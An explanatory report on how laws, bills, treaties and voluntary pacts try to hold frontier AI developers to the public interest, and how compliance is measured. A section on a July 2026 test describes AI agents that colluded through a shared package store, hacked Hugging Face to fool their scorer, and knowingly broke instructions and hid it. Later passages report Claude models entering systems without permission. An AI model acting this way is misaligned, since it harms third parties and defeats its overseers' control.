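# Can laws and international agreements keep AI developers to the public interest, and who would evade them?

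## What can law ask of AI developers, and whom must it reach?

A small number of organisations, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Most are private companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, but a state body could also be one. Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed national laws and treaties to make these developers serve the public as well as their owners or their state. The proposals range from compulsory safety tests to limits on how fast the models may improve. All of them face the objection that rules bind only those who accept them, so a rival company, a hostile state or a government that exempts itself can carry on while law-abiding developers slow down.

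Breaking a binding rule has legal consequences, such as a fine, a lost licence or an order to stop, while breaking a voluntary commitment may damage only a company's reputation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

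### Chips and compute

A law needs something that inspectors can find and measure. An AI model is difficult to regulate this way because it is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. But making a frontier model takes a lot of physical equipment. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of those numbers until the model's outputs improve, and it runs on tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres, many of them from the American company Nvidia.

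Compute means the computation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, but a real training run uses perhaps 40% of that capacity. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months. Hobbyists can't afford this. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and if the trend since 2020 continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

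Lawmakers have therefore taken an interest in compute thresholds and in export controls on chips. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. An export control is a law that bans selling goods or technology abroad or requires a license to do so.

### The July 2026 incident

An accident in July 2026 shaped the present debate. Early that month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that act by themselves over many steps, through a test of hacking skill named ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those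 tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 700 took part, and they managed to run their own code on its servers. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack lay outside their task. OpenAI's own report says the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the compromise ended, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. METR's terms with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's safeguards from the investigation, which also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

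People disagree about how much this incident shows. An engineer quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) thought such a break-in was possible with technology available well outside the leading laboratories. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, grants that the damage was minimal but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm. His essay calls for slower progress for two reasons, the incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that a UN panel of 40 scientists drew two lessons. The first is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The second, which is more serious, is that present training methods can produce agents that knowingly break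 safety instructions and hide it. The second lesson matters more for law because better cybersecurity would not fix the problem.

### The public interest and the developer's interest

Most statutes use the phrase "public interest" loosely, but as an aim for AI law it has at least three parts. The first is safety from catastrophes, including AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons and a loss of control in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. The second is a fair distribution of the gains from AI within and between countries. The third is accountability, which means that those who decide how the technology develops should answer to the citizens who live with the result.

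The parts of the public interest can conflict. A law that licensed only three careful companies might be safe, but it would also make those companies very rich. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), India has argued that governance must not be used to freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. Accountability also matters, even when a company's proposals are good. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace by asking who should set it. Karpf agreed that commercial racing is dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

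A developer left alone would not serve these aims, mostly because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $100 million in lost sales and prevents an expected $500 million of harm, of which only $50 million would have fallen on the developer. The extra testing would benefit society but leave the developer $50 million worse off. The July incident followed this pattern, since OpenAI ran the test but the servers belonged to Hugging Face.

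Markets correct part of the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an industry in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally drives those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the provider may spend too little, because others collect part of the value its safety work creates. If that is right, a rule does the most good when it applies to the provider, which in practice means the frontier developer.

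Testing also delays release, and a company that holds back a model for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Governments face the same choice when they suspect that other countries are being less careful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 specialists, includes the expert view that competition will push firms to release models even when they privately think serious harm is probable. More hopeful comments in the study suggest that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for fear of the backlash, and that they could set up a shared insurance company to police each other. Amodei also believes that a "race to the top", in which recruits and customers reward the more careful company, works against this pressure. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier,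 Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation.

These pressures work only as far as outsiders can tell a careful company from a careless one, and developers keep much of the relevant information private. Lawsuits have a similar weakness. Victims can already sue, but they may struggle to trace a harm to one design choice when the model's developer, the application's maker and the user all contributed to it.

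### From treaty to model

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and no international body gives orders to AI companies. Those states pass laws that bind developers on their territory or in their market, and the developers shape their models through training, testing, safeguards and decisions about release. A treaty changes what a model does only if states and developers carry it out at each of these steps.

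"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026, proposes similar measures. It calls on companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators, and on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks the members of the United Nations for an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The Call is not binding. It sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

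Regulation can fail at three points. First, the rule itself may not serve the public interest, because the people who wrote it served someone else or because the technology has since changed. Compute thresholds could become outdated in this way, since they count the FLOP used in training, and developers now also improve a model's results by using more compute while it answers. Legislation takes years, during which the best models improve from month to month.

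A sound rule may also go unenforced. Verification is gathering evidence on whether a party keeps a rule, and enforcement is what others do to stop, punish or reverse a breach. Amodei's first proposal, which concerns verification, is that each company take in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors with employee-like access to its models and training processes, much as some banks have government supervisors working among their staff. Reporting channels are of little use unless the parties agree on what they must report. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other, but The Tribune objects that they have not settled what counts as an incident.

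Finally, the rule may not reach the developers it most needs to bind. AI companies can relocate to escape a strict jurisdiction, and an agreement among most of them does not bind the rest. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) conclude that if one major company defected from an industry pact to slow down, almost as much risk would remain as before. They therefore argue that government must write any such pact into law. In mid-September 2026, President Trump showed no interest in doing so, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the companies' appeals as fearmongering.

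### Four kinds of evader

Evaders differ in what they have promised and in who has power over them. A cheating party is a state that joins an agreement and secretly breaks it. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons but kept developing them in hidden laboratories.

An outsider is a state that never joins an agreement or openly leaves it. It breaks no promise, but it can weaken an agreement more than a member that secretly violates it. If the Call for Control became a treaty with only its initial signatories, the United States and China would both be outsiders. Those two countries produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, according to figures in Bengio and colleagues.

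A rogue actor is a state, company or group that defies rules most others accept. One example is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A company that secretly trained a model its country's law forbade would be another.

The hardest case for a legal system is the regime actor, a government that puts its own power or advantage before the public interest and exempts itself or its favoured developers from the rules. Critics of American surveillance after 2001 describe something close to this. The National Security Agency intercepted communications without the warrants that a 1978 statute required, and in 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits. The programme's defenders thought it lawful and necessary, as governments in this position usually do. Often a government doesn't have to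 break the law, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act contain a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes military or intelligence uses.

### When obeying pays

Some actors keep rules out of conviction. For the others there is a simple condition, which economists of crime have used for decades. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the probability of detection, and F the penalty on those whom the authorities catch. A calculating actor obeys when

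p × F > G.

Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by skipping a required safety process and has a 50% chance of being caught. To deter it, half the penalty must exceed $1 billion, so the full penalty must exceed $2 billion. That total includes everything the developer loses if caught. If the regulator confiscates the $1 billion gain, the additional fine must exceed $1 billion.

The penalty needed to deter a breach rises steeply as the chance of detection falls. In the example, it must exceed $10 billion if the chance is one in ten, and $100 billion, which few companies could pay, if it is one in a hundred. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, beyond some point a larger fine adds no deterrence and only better detection helps. Detection must also lead to punishment. If the regulator finds half of all breaches and wins half of its cases, the developer has a one-in-four chance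 of being punished, and the penalty must exceed $4 billion.

The formula assumes somebody chooses to break the rule. OpenAI did not choose to attack Hugging Face, so a penalty could have worked only earlier, by giving the company a reason to isolate its agents well and watch them closely. The formula also assumes punishment can come in time. A fine does nothing for the victims of a catastrophe, which is one reason many proposals require tests and inspections before a model is released.

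The terms are harder to estimate for states. No court can fine a great power against its will, so F depends on what other states are prepared to impose through trade, technology or force, despite some harm to themselves. An outsider has accepted no rule, and detection does not harm it unless others act on what they find. A regime actor commands the police and prosecutors who would have to pursue it, so both p and F depend on the courts, legislators and journalists it does not control.

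## Which laws bind AI developers today, and which are proposed?

The US Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The binding rules come from the European Union, a few American states, South Korea and China. Outside China, these laws have similar requirements. A developer must write down how it manages severe risks, show the document to the public or a regulator, and report serious accidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around such published safety frameworks, even though governments have become less supportive of regulation since the first AI safety summit in 2023.

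### Laws in force

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market; heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the threshold also risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
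| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers training above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
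| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Developers training above 10^26 FLOP, for the safety duties | Assess and reduce risks over the model's life; report the results to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
| China, measures on generative AI (since August 2023) | Services open to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing for services that could sway public opinion; limits on political content | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under the cybersecurity and data laws |

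The EU's compute threshold is the lowest; a training run on 30,000 H100s would pass it in about ten days. The Commission's powers are the strongest outside China. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but it did not propose to change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

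The European duties apply only once a company puts a model on the market. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test.

California's law does cover models that a company uses only internally, since large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from such use. Its weak point is how it defines an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, before an event counts as a critical safety incident. In California, a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and nobody was hurt in July. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so lawyers could argue over whether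 a hacking test is one.

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. From 2028, it will require a yearly independent audit of whether a developer complies, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

China's rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users. Before a company opens an influential service to the public, it must file its algorithm and pass a security assessment, and the content must uphold "core socialist values". This gives the state a veto over release, but the rules don't apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public. In October 2026 the commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology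 that is already public through open-source releases. Such controls would keep know-how in China but wouldn't make the models safer.

### Three bills in Congress

The main American proposals grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress, as *Congress moves at tech pace* remarks. Trahan issued a revised version in November, without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill under the same name.)

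*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much a developer must prove before it goes ahead.

MONITOR would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would have the government set safety standards that models must meet. FRONTIER would license inspectors instead of developers, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess its safety work continuously. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have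 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. Every developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on it at release and notify the government of critical incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer is large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a verifier. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, one that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would escape the audit and the verifier. The regulator can raise these thresholds but not lower them, which it would need to do if developers learned to build equally dangerous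 models with less compute.

### Who inspects, and who can stop a model

SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers. Under FRONTIER, the developer picks its verifier, so verifiers depend on the companies they inspect for work and have a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the July text requires verifiers to show their independence from the industry. They also lose their licence if models they passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had flagged the fault and the developer ignored it. Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for work, but the state would have to recruit people who could earn far more at those companies, and the evaluators would answer to politicians.

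FRONTIER would give the government a limited power to block models. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days on a full one, renewable only with fresh findings. The government would carry the burden of proof at a hearing, and the developer could go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

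The Secretary could act only against a present or impending "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. FPF noted that the June draft had left out the words "single incident", but the July bill put them back. A model that did $10 million of damage in each of 500 separate attacks, $5 billion in total, would therefore fall outside the definition. A swarm like July's would qualify only if the Secretary could show that a far worse attack was foreseeable.

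The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The July attack that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

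SAFE has the most ambitious liability rule, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This should make it easier for victims to sue. FRONTIER's July version relies on fines of up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations. The fines would go to the government, so a company in Hugging Face's position would receive none of the money.

### Washington and the states

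For most of 2026, the fiercest argument was over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. The June draft would have suspended state rules on how developers build models for three years. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the suspension. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of what it took away from the states. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to transparency, audits and incident reporting. Since those are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, the act would have displaced most of the country's binding safety rules.

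That position has since collapsed. Trahan's revision would leave more protective state laws in force, and neither MONITOR nor SAFE would override them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers dislike this arrangement because they may face different rules in each state, but it lets states act while Congress does not. California published proposals on 18 November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

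The federal government can pressure states even without a federal statute. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring public safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

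None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. That is four short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well below the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, and the accord that company leaders signed with him in September is voluntary. Any binding law therefore needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

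Even a law that passed quickly would take time to apply. Most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem, though its emergency powers would begin almost at once. Under FRONTIER's July text, the regulator would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Had the bill become law on 1 January 2027 and the regulator used all its time, the compulsory assessments would have begun in mid-2028, also about 18 months later.

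### Speed limits and bans

Most of these proposals concern the safety of a particular model, but others concern the pace of development, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little human help. Amodei has pressed this point further than the other company heads. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The September essay proposed embedded evaluators first, then a pace of development that democratic governments and industry would govern together, and then coordination with China while the United States kept its export controls.

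The November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) sets out:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
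- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet set safety thresholds before they advanced further.

How much the fourth principle would slow AI development depends on how heavily AI research relies on the newest model. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months and needs the latest one to make any progress on the next. A three-month wait would stretch the cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third. If researchers can carry on with the previous model in the meantime, the wait delays them much less but also achieves less. It would be hard to enforce, because AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An inspector would have to check that one group of engineers was not using a tool available to everyone else in the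 building. Enforcing the waiting period therefore depends on the embedded evaluators.

SAFE is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, require developers to limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as allowing the centre to ban fully automated AI research.

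Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The difficulty is defining superintelligence. The summary they released with the plan described systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or could dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists criteria in the bill that include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models already do the first two, so the ban would cover products now on sale if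 any one criterion is enough, but if a system must meet all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by falling just short on one.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks careful developers can build it safely. Casar responded to the five principles by saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". They disagree about whether anyone can make such a system safe in the extra time a slower pace would allow; if no one can, a 90-day wait only postpones the danger.

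### Incumbents, queues and self-written rules

Economists have long warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that regulates it and uses the rules to keep rivals out. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Licensing favours large companies because the lawyers and testers cost about the same whether a firm sells one model or twenty. A delay that is only an inconvenience for an established company may also bankrupt a newcomer with a single product.

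Defenders of frontier rules usually reply that the rules exempt small firms. A start-up that cannot afford 10^26 FLOP has no obligations under the American state laws or FRONTIER, and one that can has already spent so much that an audit is a minor cost. This is a good reply for reporting and audits, but it works less well for MONITOR, because waiting for approval would delay the well-funded challengers who might compete with the leaders. Approval before release would also be a heavy burden for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because a regulator would have good reason to hesitate over a model that cannot be recalled.

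Sacks also objects that a queue for approval in Washington would hand the lead to China. This applies to MONITOR and to SAFE's tests before release, but hardly to FRONTIER, under which a developer may release a model without approval unless the Secretary intervenes. Chinese companies also wait for approval from the Cyberspace Administration, but this is a weak answer to Sacks because the Chinese check delays public launch, not the training of the next model. A better answer is that the damage depends on the length of the queue. A two-week review would matter little to a country with a lead of several months, while 90 days added to every generation could use up the lead within a year or two. Amodei's plan relies on export controls on chips to keep China from speeding up while American companies slow down, so it works only if those controls do.

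The third complaint is that companies write their own rules, and the critics have the better evidence on this point. California requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide how much risk is too much, so a company that promised little could still comply. FRONTIER would add minimum requirements for the frameworks. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said when the SAFE outline appeared. Defenders of the Californian approach answer that officials do not yet know enough to set good technical standards, and that publication at least lets outsiders compare companies and hold them to what they wrote. But officials' lack of knowledge is a poor reason to wait if it is getting worse, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become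 more powerful.

Companies also help write the laws. On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The Next Web reported that Anthropic conceded the wording on state law was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

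The episode counts against both Anthropic and the simple version of Sacks's theory. A company that wanted a licence to shut out its rivals would have asked for a demanding one. The leaked draft suggests a more ordinary kind of influence, in which a firm supports regulation in general but softens the parts that would bind it. Amodei's November principles, published six weeks later, are stricter than the draft. Lawmakers can test how serious Anthropic is about them by checking which bill its lobbyists support.

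### Proof of public benefit

The laws in force address the risk that a model might cause a disaster or, in China, upset the political order. None requires a developer to show that a model serves the public. A model that met every requirement could still concentrate wealth in one company or put people out of work, and regulators would have no grounds to object under any frontier safety law.

FRONTIER's verifiers must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model promises $500 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model would pass. The test doesn't specify who must receive the benefits, so all $500 billion could go to shareholders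 while other people bore the risk.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act addresses ownership and control more directly. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years. Its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The company would have a legal duty to identify and prevent public harm, but it would not have to prove that it does any good. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company".

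American law has a public-interest test for broadcasting. Since 1934 the Federal Communications Commission has been allowed to license a station only if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress never defined the phrase, and commissioners of different parties have interpreted it differently. The same words in an AI law would let officials refuse to license a model that was safe but enriched only its owners, or refuse one because its developer had offended the president.

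## Do AI developers keep their promises and obey the rules?

There is more evidence on how developers treat voluntary promises than on how they treat the law. The first big promises date from 2023, while the oldest binding rules for frontier models outside China took effect only in August 2025. Judging by what they have published, the leading companies have kept most of their promises, and the smaller signatories have kept fewer than half. Both groups did worst on the promises that are hardest for outsiders to check.

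### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (attack them in search of dangerous behaviour), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do.

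Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator.

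The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

These scores measure public evidence of compliance, which may differ from actual compliance. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero, and companies have good security reasons not to disclose this. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or visual models automatically met the watermarking promises. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The study also can't show how much the promises changed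 what companies did, since some might have done the same things without them.

Companies kept some promises much better than others. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. On the security of model weights, the average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but the average cannot exceed 21% with eleven zeros and no full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public safety information with the government. Wang and colleagues blame the poor compliance partly on vague wording and partly on the lack of any system for checking. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as proof, and that companies report publicly on what they did, perhaps six months after signing.

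### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set out which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Several companies missed the deadline. By late 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

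SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored those twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on risk and no capability level at which the company would stop development. SaferAI graded the quality of the promises, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score badly.

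Companies have also disputed what they promised. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied. Part of the dispute was whether a version Google labelled "experimental" counted as a release.

A company can also rewrite a promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That argument may be correct, but it means voluntary promises give the least protection when competition is strongest.

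### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The text describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models, during training and after release, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and stops them from hacking other systems.
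2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Other accidents besides OpenAI's in July led to the clause on hacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

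The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. As the National Law Review points out, it also sets no standard for an auditor's qualifications or independence, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits. A company could therefore fail its audit without the public finding out.

One of the pact's sharpest critics is a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies that must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the former official objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out those words, the former official argues, because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The pact uses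 "will" only where the companies agree to hold regular meetings. The criticism is right about the main clauses but slightly too harsh overall, because the closing statement is firmer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

On 3 December the White House added dates, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but will find it much harder to learn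 whether the auditor is competent or what it was allowed to see.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce the accord. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long brought cases against companies that break their own privacy policies. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertised independent audits and never had them would be deceiving its customers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

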